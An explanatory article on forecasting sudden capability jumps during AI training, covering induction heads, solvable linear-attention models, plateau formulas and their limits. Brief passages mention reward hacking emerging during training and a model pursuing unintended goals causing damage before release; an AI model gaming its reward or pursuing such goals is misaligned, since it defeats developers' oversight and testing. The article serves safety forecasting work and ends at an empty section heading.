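# Using solvable models of training to anticipate capability jumps in frontier AI training runs

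## Capability jumps during training and why developers want warning

A capability jump is a large gain in some ability within a short stretch of a neural network's training. The network fails at a task for thousands of steps, then learns it in a small fraction of that time. These jumps get the most attention in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because developers cannot list in advance everything a training run will produce. One line of theory studies jumps in solvable models, which are simplified networks whose training researchers can describe with equations and solve, either exactly or by close approximation. The solutions include how long a network trains without improving much before a jump. If something similar held for frontier models, the largest and most capable of their day, a developer could know during a run that a new ability was coming, and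 roughly when.

### Loss, training and checkpoints

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at each position, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means a better prediction. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives about 2.3. The training loss is the average over many positions.

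Training lowers the loss by changing the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that fix its behaviour. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the simplest version as a rule that repeats at every step:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the set of all weights after step t, and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The minus sign means the weights move in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets the size of the move. Each step uses a different random batch of text. A run's seed is the random number that fixes its starting weights and data order, so two runs with identical settings but different seeds follow different paths.

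During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes the model for use. Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and updates to the model make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. The spacing between checkpoints limits what anyone can later learn about a jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Pythia, a public family of small language models with 154 checkpoints per run: one at the start, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. An ability that appears at step 40,300 is first visible in the checkpoint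 from step 41,000.

### The jump that induction heads cause

Most language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens to draw information from. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". At the second "cat", an induction head attends to "sat", which followed the first "cat", and raises the probability of "sat" as the next word. It then does the same for "on" and the rest of the phrase.

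Following this rule takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies some information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" also records that "cat" came before it. The induction head in a later layer can then match the current "cat" against that information. One layer is not enough in a standard transformer, because a single head compares the current token only with the token it might attend to, and "sat" alone doesn't show that "cat" came before it. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so researchers test for induction heads with repeated strings of random tokens.

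Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models up to one with 40 layers and 13 billion weights, to find out where in-context learning comes from. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. They deliberately measured it crudely, without using a particular task, as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. A model that makes good use of earlier tokens should predict later ones better.

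This measure jumped in every model with more than one layer. The gap was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there, at nearly the same value for small and large models. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model assigns about 1.5 times as much probability to the correct token at position 500 as at position 50 (on a geometric average). Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had a bump there, its only departure from a steady flattening. For the large models, all this happened in the first 1 or 2% of training.

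The team compared the model's predictions for the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. The model had become much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times there. It had become worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley". Copying from context would produce both changes.

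In small models that consist only of attention layers, Olsson and colleagues found that removing the induction heads at test time eliminated almost all in-context learning. When they changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the matching that induction heads perform, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too. They had no removal experiments for the large models, so they relied mainly on the fact that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved, and they acknowledge that other mechanisms might form in the same period.

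Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and all models with the same dataset saw the same text in the same order, so they could not measure how much chance affects when the jump occurs. It is also unusual for a jump to be visible in the training loss. The loss averages over so many tokens that, as they remark, the appearance of an ability such as arithmetic would be microscopic on the curve. A developer who watched only the training loss would see the induction jump but could miss most others.

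The jump also appears in models trained by other groups. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) examined public checkpoints of five Pythia runs and reports an induction score of 0.019, out of a maximum of 1, after 1.07 billion tokens and 0.93 at the next checkpoint, around 2.1 billion. All five runs jumped at the same point. In the first generation of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the ability to copy repeated sequences was still below Howe's threshold at 8 billion tokens and above it at 12 billion. Howe is an independent researcher working alone, and the preprint has no known peer review. If the figures hold, the jump is general but happens after different numbers of tokens in different models, so a forecaster needs something that explains the timing.

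### Three meanings of emergence

Researchers often call abilities that appear suddenly "emergent", and they use the word for different things.

Emergence most often refers to abilities that appear with scale. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, mainly at Google, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Their paper is the most cited on the subject, according to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. In the standard example, three-digit addition, models could barely do the task up to a certain size, above which performance rose sharply. Critics reply that part of the suddenness comes from scoring answers as either right or wrong. Emergence in this sense is seen by comparing finished models, each from a different training run.

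Emergence within a run is a change in one model over time. In the standard example, the induction jump, the model lacks an ability at one checkpoint and has it at a later one.

An ability can also appear after pretraining, through reinforcement learning or better use of a model whose weights are fixed. CSET gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to "think step by step" and made models much better at mathematical tasks without further training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) has a separate chapter on reasoning models, whose abilities come from reinforcement learning combined with search at the time of answering. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, describes improvements as increasingly concentrated in post-training.

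The focus here is on jumps within a run and how far lessons from them carry over to scale and to post-training. There is some direct evidence for the connection to scale. Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size. They looked for the first checkpoint at which a model's most likely next token was correct on a small repetition task. The ability arrived abruptly, at very different steps for different seeds. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, but all ten seeds did at both 160 and 410 million weights. Larger models acquired it earlier on average.

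Together, these facts are almost enough to explain a jump in ability across model sizes. If models of every size train for the same number of steps, and small ones tend to need more steps than they get, then the finished small models mostly lack the ability and the finished large ones have it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats emergent abilities as transitions that occur during training. The evidence from Baherwani and colleagues is still narrow, because their largest model is tiny by current standards and each test was a single short prompt.

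In the same experiments, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint with the ability and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the difference in performance, which indicates that the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked those attention patterns and that the rest of its network was largely ready to use them.

Solvable models of training apply less directly to post-training. Reinforcement learning also updates the weights step by step and produces checkpoints, so abrupt gains could occur there, and Olsson and colleagues mention reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) as a problem that can emerge in such a phase change. But in reinforcement learning the model learns from scores on its own attempts, while the theory of the induction jump describes next-token prediction. When a better prompt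 brings out an ability the model already had, the weights have not changed, so a theory of how they change can't predict when this will happen.

"Emergence" also has a stricter meaning. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) finds that language-model researchers apply the word to sudden benchmark gains or to any capacity that nobody explicitly trained, and contrasts this with its much longer history in science. Berti and colleagues adopt the paper's standard, which requires a compact internal mechanism that explains the ability. Induction heads come close to meeting it in small models, but Berti and colleagues note that most of the 137 abilities that Wei's team catalogued remain untested against it. This is a particular problem for theory-based forecasts, because an equation for how a circuit forms is of little use when nobody has found the circuit.

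### What a warning would buy

The usual safeguard is to test a model before releasing it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025) explains why that can be too late. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, points out that before release, someone can steal the weights, employees can misuse the model, and a model that pursues unintended goals could do damage during internal use or even training. It adds that training is harder to undo than release, because a company can withdraw a public model and remove the risk from outside users, but once the weights exist, stopping the run does not remove the risk of theft. METR supports testing before release and also asks for earlier tests and better forecasts.

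Advance warning of a new ability would give a developer time to prepare a test for it, and good tests are slow to build. According to CSET, almost a year passed after GPT-4's release before researchers had designed and run trials of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Warning would also give the developer time to secure the run. In late October 2026, NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. An hour's warning would not have been enough for that work. Finally, warning would let a developer stop or change the run before the dangerous ability appeared, which testing alone cannot do. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out the highest level of cyberattack capability in its unreleased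 Astra model, it had already trained the model.

### Forecasting and testing

Developers test a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, by running it on a set of tasks. The results show only part of what the model can do at that point. CSET stresses that tests can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, because a better prompt or tool might still bring it out. More frequent checkpoints shorten the delay before a developer discovers a jump, but the developer still discovers it only after it has happened.

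A theory-based forecast starts from the training process. When the steps in the update rule above are very small, the weights follow a smooth path that obeys a differential equation. Mathematicians can solve that equation for some simplified networks. Farid cites deep linear networks, which learn the components of a task one after another, with waits between them whose length depends on the starting weights. A developer knows the starting weights, the learning rate and the data before the ability exists, so in principle they could calculate the date of the jump while the model still scores zero on every test of the ability.

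Forecasters can also watch a model's internals, or even its loss, for signs of an approaching jump, but it is easy to mistake detection for prediction. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds, and they acquired the induction ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. One rule raised an alarm when the training loss fell below a threshold, with the best threshold chosen in hindsight. It ranked the runs almost perfectly by when they acquired the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect), but its median lead time, the gap between alarm and event, was only 50 steps. The rule was detecting the drop in loss as it happened, which Howe calls a nowcast, and could be mistaken for an excellent forecast if judged by its correlation alone.

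To act on a forecast, developers need to know three things, and the first is which capability is coming. This requires defining the capability's arrival as a measurable event, and the definition can be flawed. Howe first defined arrival as the point where a run reached half of its own highest score, but found that one late outlier in a Pythia run broke this definition, and switched to a fixed threshold for all runs. More basically, CSET points out that nobody can predict a capability that nobody thought to measure.

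The second question is when the jump will occur. A forecaster has to predict the training step or token count early enough that the lead time, converted into days, gives the developer enough time for its planned response.

Developers also need to know how certain a forecast is. A single predicted date is not very useful without a range around it, and a 90% confidence range should contain the true date in about nine runs out of ten. The forecaster also has to count misses and false alarms, which are alarms in runs where the capability never arrives. Ordinary training seldom produces such runs, so Howe created "blocked runs", in which the data or the architecture made the ability impossible to form. The false alarm rate matters because acting on an alarm is expensive. In the filing that NDTV covered, Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay its revenue and leave it behind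 its competitors.

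## How solvable attention models produce plateaus and sudden drops

To calculate when a jump will happen from a run's settings alone, theorists need a network whose training equations they can solve. For in-context learning, they mostly use a single attention layer without the softmax, trained on small regression problems. This network is very different from a language model, but its loss curve also has long plateaus and sudden drops, and the equations explain both.

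### The task and the network

The task is in-context linear regression. Each prompt holds N worked examples, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), followed by a new input x*, and the network has to predict its output y*. Each x is a list of d random numbers, and every y in a prompt follows from its x by the same linear rule, y = Wx. If x and y are single numbers, a prompt might be 1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 → ?, and the answer is 12 because W is 3. W changes from prompt to prompt and averages zero, so a network gains nothing by storing one value of W in its weights. It has to work W out from the examples, which means the task tests only in-context learning.

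The inputs vary more in some directions than in others. If x held people's heights and arm spans, most of the variation would lie along the direction in which both rise together, and little along the direction in which one rises while the other falls. The covariance matrix Λ of the inputs has the d independent directions of variation as its eigenvectors and the variances along them as its eigenvalues. Below, s is the variance along one direction and S is the sum of the variances along all d directions.

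An ordinary attention head multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores each earlier token by the dot product of the current token's query with the earlier token's key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores, divided by N, as the weights.

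On the regression task, when the outputs are single numbers, the prediction of a linear attention head reduces to a short formula:

ŷ = v βᵀ U x*

Here v is a value weight, U is a matrix that combines the key and query weights, and β is the average of yₙxₙ over the examples in the prompt. If the rule is y = w·x, then β is close to Λw, which is w with each component multiplied by the variance of the data in that direction. To recover w, the network has to divide each component by that variance, so training has to find one number for each data direction, roughly the reciprocal of its variance.

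Linear attention is not a linear model, because its prediction multiplies inputs by outputs and weights by other weights. Multiplying weights together causes the plateaus. Theorists already knew this effect from deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinear function between them. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli published exact solutions for the training of these networks in 2014, and the method for attention builds on them.

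### One logistic curve for each data direction

The simplest full solution comes from Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*. They use one head, and their outputs are vectors of d numbers, like the inputs. Along each data direction the prediction depends on just two weights, an output weight p and a query weight q. Training brings their product pq to a final value of 1/s∞, where

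s∞ = ((N + 1)s + S) / N

With a very long prompt, s∞ equals s, and the final value is the reciprocal of the variance. With a short prompt, the final value is lower because the examples give a noisy estimate of the rule, and a smaller weight reduces the average error.

Mainali and Teixeira work in the small-step limit described earlier, known as gradient flow. The two weights then obey a pair of differential equations:

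τ dp/dt = q (1 − p q s∞)

τ dq/dt = p (1 − p q s∞)

with τ = 1/(ηPs²). Time t counts epochs, or passes through the training set. The learning rate is η, and P is the number of tasks, meaning different rules W, in the training set. The variance appears squared because it acts twice, once through the examples in the prompt and once through the new input.

The bracket measures how much is left to learn. It starts close to 1 and reaches 0 when the direction is fully learned. The factors outside the bracket make p grow in proportion to q, and q in proportion to p. If both are tiny, both grow very slowly, and if both are exactly zero, they never change. The point p = q = 0 is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Training that starts near this point moves away from it slowly.

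One more step turns the pair into a single equation. The difference p² − q² never changes during training, so if the two weights start equal they stay equal. Write a for the product pq. By the product rule its rate of change is (p² + q²)(1 − a s∞)/τ, and when p equals q, p² + q² is 2a. This gives

τ da/dt = 2a (1 − a s∞)

which is the logistic equation, familiar from populations that grow in proportion to their size until they approach a limit. If a starts at a small value ε, the solution is

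a(t) = (1/s∞) · ε / (ε + (1/s∞ − ε) e^(−2t/τ))

and the transition comes at about

t* ≈ (1/(2ηPs²)) · ln(1/(s∞ε))

At t* the product a has reached half its final value, and about three-quarters of that direction's drop in loss has already happened.

For four data directions with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a context length N of 31, and ε = 0.0001, the formulas give the following values in units of 1/(ηP).

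| Variance s | Final value of pq | Transition time t* | Rise from 10% to 90% of final value | Loss left afterwards (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.25 | 31 | 24 to 38 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 2.92 | 57 | 45 to 69 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 4.19 | 133 | 106 to 161 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 560 | 451 to 670 | 14% |

Every direction follows the same smooth law, but squaring the variance spreads out the transitions, so the total loss falls in steps. The first two steps nearly merge, while between the third and fourth the loss barely changes for almost 300 units of training time. The last 14% of the loss remains because the network divides by the average variance over all prompts, and the variance of the 31 inputs in any one prompt differs slightly from that average.

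During the plateau before the fourth step, the product grows steadily while the loss barely changes. To get from 0.0001 to 7.38, the product has to double about 16 times, and each doubling takes about 35 units. When the product reaches 1% of its final value, this direction has made only 2% of its drop in loss, so the first nine or ten doublings, more than half of the wait, are practically invisible on the loss curve. Direct measurements of p and q would show them growing exponentially the whole time.

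The drop looks more sudden when the starting weights are smaller. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2τ whatever ε is, while the wait before it grows with ln(1/ε). In the example, the rise takes roughly 40% as long as the wait. If ε were ten thousand times smaller, it would take a little over 20% as long.

A forecaster using the formula would need to know the variances more accurately than ε. Starting with ε ten times smaller delays the fourth transition from 560 to about 676, while underestimating the corresponding direction's variance by only 10% would move the predicted time to nearly 700. The number of tasks, P, hardly matters, because an epoch contains P weight updates and P cancels when time is counted in updates. At a learning rate of 0.01, the four transitions come after about 3,100, 5,700, 13,300 and 56,000 updates.

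Mainali and Teixeira compared the formulas with simulated training of the same network. The loss and the batch-averaged weights closely followed the predicted curves. This confirms the approximations used to derive the formulas, such as ignoring the new input's own small contribution to the attention sum, but it doesn't test whether the network resembles larger ones.

### One drop or several

Training does not always produce a staircase. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of writing the same layer, this time with several heads and single-number outputs. In the merged version, which theoretical studies often use, each head has one value weight v and one full matrix U that combines keys and queries. In the separate version, each head has its own key and query matrices, as in real transformers.

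The merged network has only two kinds of fixed point, meaning settings of the weights at which training would stand still. One is the saddle point where all weights are zero, and the other is the finished solution. With no resting place in between, the loss has one plateau and then one abrupt drop. The escape time, which is how long training takes to leave the plateau, is approximately

t ≈ (τ₀/‖Λ²‖) · ln(1/w)

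where w is the overall size of the starting weights and τ₀ is a time constant, which plays the part of 1/(ηP) above. The quantity ‖Λ²‖ sums up all the variances in one number (square each variance, then take the root of the sum of the squares of the results). It is about 0.19 for the four variances in the example. The wait is then about 24τ₀ if w is 0.01, and about 49τ₀ if w is 0.0001, so starting weights a hundred times smaller only double it. When all the variances equal 1, Zhang and colleagues solve the entire course of training exactly, and the solution is again a logistic curve.

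The merged network's loss drops only once because the single number v multiplies the whole matrix U. As v grows, it speeds up learning in every data direction at once. Early in training, U grows in the shape of Λ², which already contains all the directions.

Mainali and Teixeira's network also merges keys and queries, yet it produces a staircase, probably because its outputs are vectors. In their set-up, the rules W share the data's directions and the weights start aligned with those directions, so each direction has its own pair p and q, with no weight common to all of them. On this reading, the number of drops depends on whether the directions share a weight that has to grow first.

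In the simplest case of the separate version, each head has one key vector k, one query vector q and one value weight v, and the prediction is the sum of v(βᵀk)(q·x*) over the heads. Each head can learn only one data direction, so the network needs at least d heads to learn all d directions. There is a fixed point for every subset of directions that can be learned while the rest stay at zero, which gives 2ᵈ fixed points, or 16 for four directions. Training that starts from small weights passes near only five of the 16. It starts near zero and learns the four directions one at a time, in order of decreasing variance. This is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because training moves from the neighbourhood of one saddle point to the next, and the loss plateaus at each.

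Zhang and colleagues simulated this with the same four variances and context length as in the example above, from six random sets of starting weights. The loss dropped four times, and at each drop the key weights of one more head lined up with the next eigenvector of Λ. The plateaus matched their formula, which gives the same percentages as the table, although the two networks learn in different ways.

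A network stopped on one of these plateaus performs principal component regression, a standard statistical method that keeps only the few directions in which the data vary most and fits the rule along those. After two drops in the example, the network predicts y using only the two most variable of the four directions. With very long prompts, its remaining loss is the sum of the variances of the two unused directions, here 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 out of a total of 1. In-context learning is therefore present from the first drop and improves with each later one, whereas in the merged network the whole ability appears at once.

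The separate version also has a different law for the waiting time. While a head is learning its direction, its three weights v, k and q have the same size, and in the notation used above that size obeys

τ₀ dv/dt = s² v² (1 − s∞ v³)

Because three weights multiply each other instead of two, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its square. For small v, the wait is about τ₀/(s²v₀), where v₀ is the starting size. A head that starts ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as long, whereas in the merged network the same reduction only adds a fixed amount to the wait. The wait is still inversely proportional to the square of the variance, so later plateaus last longer. In simulations, larger starting weights shortened the plateaus in both versions.

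Real heads have keys and queries of higher rank, so one head can handle several directions. The rank R is the number of key–query pairs that share the head's value weight. In simulations with eight directions, rank 1 gave eight plateaus, rank 2 gave four clear ones and rank 4 gave two. The long plateaus occur while a new head's weights grow from near zero. Once its value weight has grown, the head's remaining key–query pairs learn faster, so the model learns their directions after a brief plateau or none.

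Checks by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference between the versions doesn't depend on the simplest set-up. When they put the softmax back, the merged network still had one drop and the separate rank-one network still had several, with much slower training in between. The pattern also held when they trained the networks to predict every output in the prompt instead of only the last, and when they used inputs with 32 and 64 dimensions, although the curves were noisier.

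The two versions can express the same functions if there are enough heads, and they converge to the same final solution on the same data. They differ only in whether a head stores one matrix or the product of two. This difference determines whether the network makes one jump or one for each data direction, and it changes how the waiting time depends on the starting weights. So a forecaster can't infer the number of jumps from the task or from the finished model's performance. Also, results about merged attention, which are common in the theoretical literature, may predict a single jump where a real transformer would improve in stages.

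### The same pattern in other architectures

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the account to a broad class of networks. It describes a layer as a sum of similar units, which are neurons in a fully connected layer, kernels (small filters that slide across the input) in a convolutional layer, and heads in an attention layer.

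In all of these models, any fixed point of a narrow network corresponds to fixed points of a wider network of the same type that compute exactly the same function, with the extra units idle or duplicated. So a network of ten heads can stall at the best solution available to one head. Two units with identical weights also receive identical gradients and remain identical, and in many networks a unit whose weights are zero stays at zero. Training that starts near such a configuration therefore behaves for a while like training a narrower network. When it leaves, it typically brings one or a few more units into use, and the network goes on to the best solution available at the new width.

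Which units or directions grow first depends on the type of network. In linear networks, the data determine the order because they set the rate at which weights grow exponentially along each direction. In linear attention, the starting weights determine the order because each head's growth rate is proportional to the square of its weight, which gives the largest head a strong advantage. Under the simplest such law, dv/dt = v², a head that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at time 99, when a head that started at 0.005 has reached only 0.0099.

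The three researchers drew predictions from this and confirmed them in simulations. Adding neurons to a linear network that already has enough of them hardly changes its loss curve. Adding heads to linear attention shortens the plateaus, because the largest random starting values are closer together when there are more of them. If all data directions are equally strong, a linear network loses every plateau except the first, while linear attention keeps its plateaus but they are shorter.

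The attention result makes the timing of jumps depend on the random seed, which makes them harder to forecast. The spread between seeds in Baherwani and colleagues' small Pythia models is consistent with this, but only suggestive. Those models have many layers and a softmax and are trained on real text, while the theory of how training moves from saddle to saddle covers two-layer networks without a softmax.

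Not every network learns in stages. Networks with the common tanh activation function can start out like linear ones and then miss the saddle points, so they may not show stages. Large random starting weights also remove the stages, as does any design in which a single unit can express the full solution. Merged attention is such a design, which is another explanation for its single drop. Plateaus and sudden drops can still follow smooth, rapid early improvement, as they did in linear networks that started with large weights in a simple, low-rank pattern.

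### Stalls at simpler n-grams

Regression on random numbers is far from predicting text. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) study a closer task, made of tokens, in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*. An n-gram language model picks each token at random, with probabilities that depend only on the previous n − 1 tokens. In the in-context version, every training sequence comes from a different n-gram model, so the transformer has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. It can do this by finding every earlier occurrence of the last n − 1 tokens and counting which tokens came next. For n = 2, this is close to what an induction head does, with a tally over all earlier occurrences of the current token.

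Shorter counts give cruder predictions. A 1-gram count only measures how often each token appears in the sequence. A 2-gram count uses the current token, and a 3-gram count uses the last two tokens. When Varre and colleagues trained a transformer on 4-gram sequences, its test loss plateaued at levels that matched these simpler counts in turn before it reached the level of the 4-gram count.

Their explanation starts from the gradient. For the cross-entropy loss that language models use (the negative logarithm described earlier, averaged over text), the gradient is an average over sequences of the error in the predicted probabilities multiplied by the change in the predictions from a small change in each weight. Suppose that the predictions, and their response to small changes in the weights, depend only on the last two tokens. Then only the error relative to the best possible prediction from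 two tokens affects the average. If the transformer already makes that prediction, the gradient is zero. Using a third token would lower the loss, but no small change in the weights makes the predictions begin to depend on it.

Varre and colleagues then constructed weight settings of this kind for a simplified transformer with two attention layers, for every k-gram count up to n. They call these settings near-stationary points because the gradient vanishes there only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. These stalls differ from those in the regression networks, where training slows because the weights for the next piece of the solution are still close to zero. The result usefully covers cross-entropy loss and attention that keeps its softmax. It identifies where training slows down but gives no formula for how long, which a forecaster would also need.

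### What the solutions assume

The waiting-time formulas all depend on small starting weights. Zhang and colleagues varied the starting scale and found that the plateaus shrank as it grew, until at the largest scales the loss decayed along a smooth exponential curve. Practical networks usually start at intermediate scales, where the simulated curves looked like a mixture of the two shapes. Zhang and colleagues compare these mixed curves to those seen when induction heads form in models trained on natural text. A real jump may therefore be more gradual than the theory predicts, with a less clearly defined moment of escape from the plateau.

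The formulas also assume gradient flow, whereas large training runs take finite steps on noisy batches. Most of these runs use optimisers such as Adam, which divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Near a saddle point, where gradients are tiny, this makes the steps much larger than in plain gradient descent, so the waiting times above wouldn't carry over unchanged.

The reliance on synthetic data is perhaps the most serious restriction for forecasting. In the regression task the variances are part of the problem's definition, so anyone can insert them into the formula. For written text, a forecaster would have to estimate the directions and their strengths, and the forecast would be sensitive to errors in those estimates, as described above. Mainali and Teixeira's solution also requires the rules and the starting weights to line up with the data's directions. Memorising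 can't help in this task either, since W averages zero. When Zhang and colleagues changed the distribution of rules so that memorising helped, the network developed both abilities together and the dynamics changed. They also point to earlier experiments in which transformers acquired in-context learning and then lost it over long training, which a network with only one thing to learn can't reproduce.

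The regression results use squared loss (the squared difference between predicted and true output) and networks with a single attention layer. The induction circuit spans two layers, so none of the regression formulas describes the induction jump. Mainali and Teixeira report signs of staged learning in small attention-only transformers with a softmax, using measures that the theory suggested, but they had no equation for when the stages occur in those models.

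## Turning a plateau formula into a forecast date

To predict a jump before training starts, a forecaster needs the size of the starting weights and the variances of the data, and a small error in a variance changes the predicted date a lot. In the solvable models, a hidden quantity keeps growing during a plateau even though the loss is nearly flat. A forecaster who can measure that quantity during the run can extrapolate its growth to predict the date of the jump.

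### Extrapolating the hidden quantity

The slowest direction of the staircase example, with variance 0.1, shows how this would work. Its hidden quantity is the product pq, which obeys a logistic equation. While pq is small, it grows almost exponentially at a rate of 2/τ, or 0.02 per unit of time.

Suppose the forecaster measures the product at time 230 and finds 0.01. The final value is about 7.4, so the product is about 0.14% of the way there. This direction has lowered the total loss by only about 0.02% of its starting value, and on a real loss curve the variation between batches would hide so small a change. The remaining wait is

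wait ≈ ln(final value / current value) / growth rate = ln(7.4 / 0.01) / 0.02 ≈ 330

which puts the jump at time 560, as the full formula does. The starting weights no longer appear in the calculation.

The growth rate matters most. If the estimate is 10% too high, the predicted wait is 300 units, and if it is 10% too low, 367. An error in the final value matters less because it enters the formula through a logarithm, so getting it wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by only 35 units. The error from the growth rate is proportional to the remaining wait, so the forecast is least certain when the lead time is longest. With 100 units to go, the same 10% error shifts the date by only about 10 units.

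The forecaster also has to estimate the rate, which takes at least two readings. If each reading may be off by 10% in either direction, two readings 50 units apart can give a rate that is wrong by 20%. Taking them 200 units apart reduces the worst-case error to 5%, but the earlier reading is then about 55 times smaller than the later one, and in a real network it would be harder to tell from noise.

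### What the extrapolation assumes

In the staircase model, the forecaster knows to watch pq because somebody has already solved the model. In other networks, researchers usually learn what to watch only after the jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, defines a progress measure as a number computed from a model's internals that changes continuously while a mechanism forms. Researchers typically derive it from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. The best-developed case is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples early and learns to answer unseen ones only much later. Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered networks that had grokked modular addition and found that the circuit behind the general solution had been growing throughout the plateau.

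Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, come closer to what a forecaster would do. They trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list, and measured what share of its attention fell on the right positions. This share rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved, and eventually went from near 0 to near 0.8. The measure also tracks a cause of the jump, since training converged sooner when they strengthened attention to the right positions. But they could compute it only because they knew which positions were right, and as Baherwani and colleagues point out, ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern.

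One measure that Mainali and Teixeira proposed has a similar problem, because it tracks how close a weight matrix is to its final state, which is unknown until the run ends. Their other measures, such as the number of directions that carry most of a matrix's strength, can be computed from the current weights alone. They suggest using these to decide when to run behavioural tests, a more modest use than predicting a date.

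A forecaster must also know how the quantity grows. Suppose a weight is 0.01 and is currently growing by 2% per unit of time. If it grows exponentially, it reaches 1 after 230 units. If its growth is proportional to its square, as in the linear attention heads with separate keys and queries, it takes about 50 units. If it grows by a constant amount, it takes almost 5,000. All three look alike over a short stretch, and only a longer series of checkpoints can distinguish them.

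Constant growth is a realistic case, because the optimiser can produce it. Muon is a recent optimiser that rescales each weight matrix's update so that every direction in it has equal strength. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, note that DeepSeek used it to train its V4 model. They analysed a simplified version, without momentum, on the same in-context regression task with linear attention. Under simplified Muon, the heads all grow at once and at a constant rate, instead of learning one after another, and training passes no saddle points. The time to learn a direction varies as the inverse cube root of its variance, so a direction with variance 0.1 takes 1.6 times as long as one with variance 0.4. Under gradient flow, it takes 16 times as long. The result assumes weights that start out aligned with the data's directions and, in its simplest form, very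 long prompts. If the result carries over to large models, applying the staircase formula to a run trained with Muon would predict jumps that don't happen.

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) calls the exact dynamics of Adam, the usual alternative to gradient descent, analytically intractable. In *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) found that a close relative of Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, escapes saddle points more easily than gradient descent in simplified networks. If Adam behaves similarly, a date calculated for gradient descent would tend to be too late for a run that uses Adam.

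Mainali and Teixeira also hold the learning rate constant, while developers of large models normally change it during a run. Under plain gradient descent, the growth rate is proportional to the learning rate, so a forecaster who knows the schedule can correct for this by adding up the learning rates of the steps instead of counting the steps. For example, if the schedule halved the learning rate just after time 230, the remaining wait would double to 660 units. The correction is only approximate for Adam, because its step sizes also depend on recent gradients.

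Finally, the extrapolation assumes that nothing else in the network interferes. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, attention heads with random starting weights almost surely have different escape times, so one starts growing first. The proof does not establish whether that head goes on to learn the feature, so a forecaster tracking it might be tracking the wrong head. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses attention training as a series of stages. In the first stage, two other weight matrices grow into a simple structure while the query and key weights stay tiny, because the term that would drive their exponential growth is zero. Someone watching only the query and key weights would have nothing to extrapolate until that stage ended.

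### A model of learning where to attend

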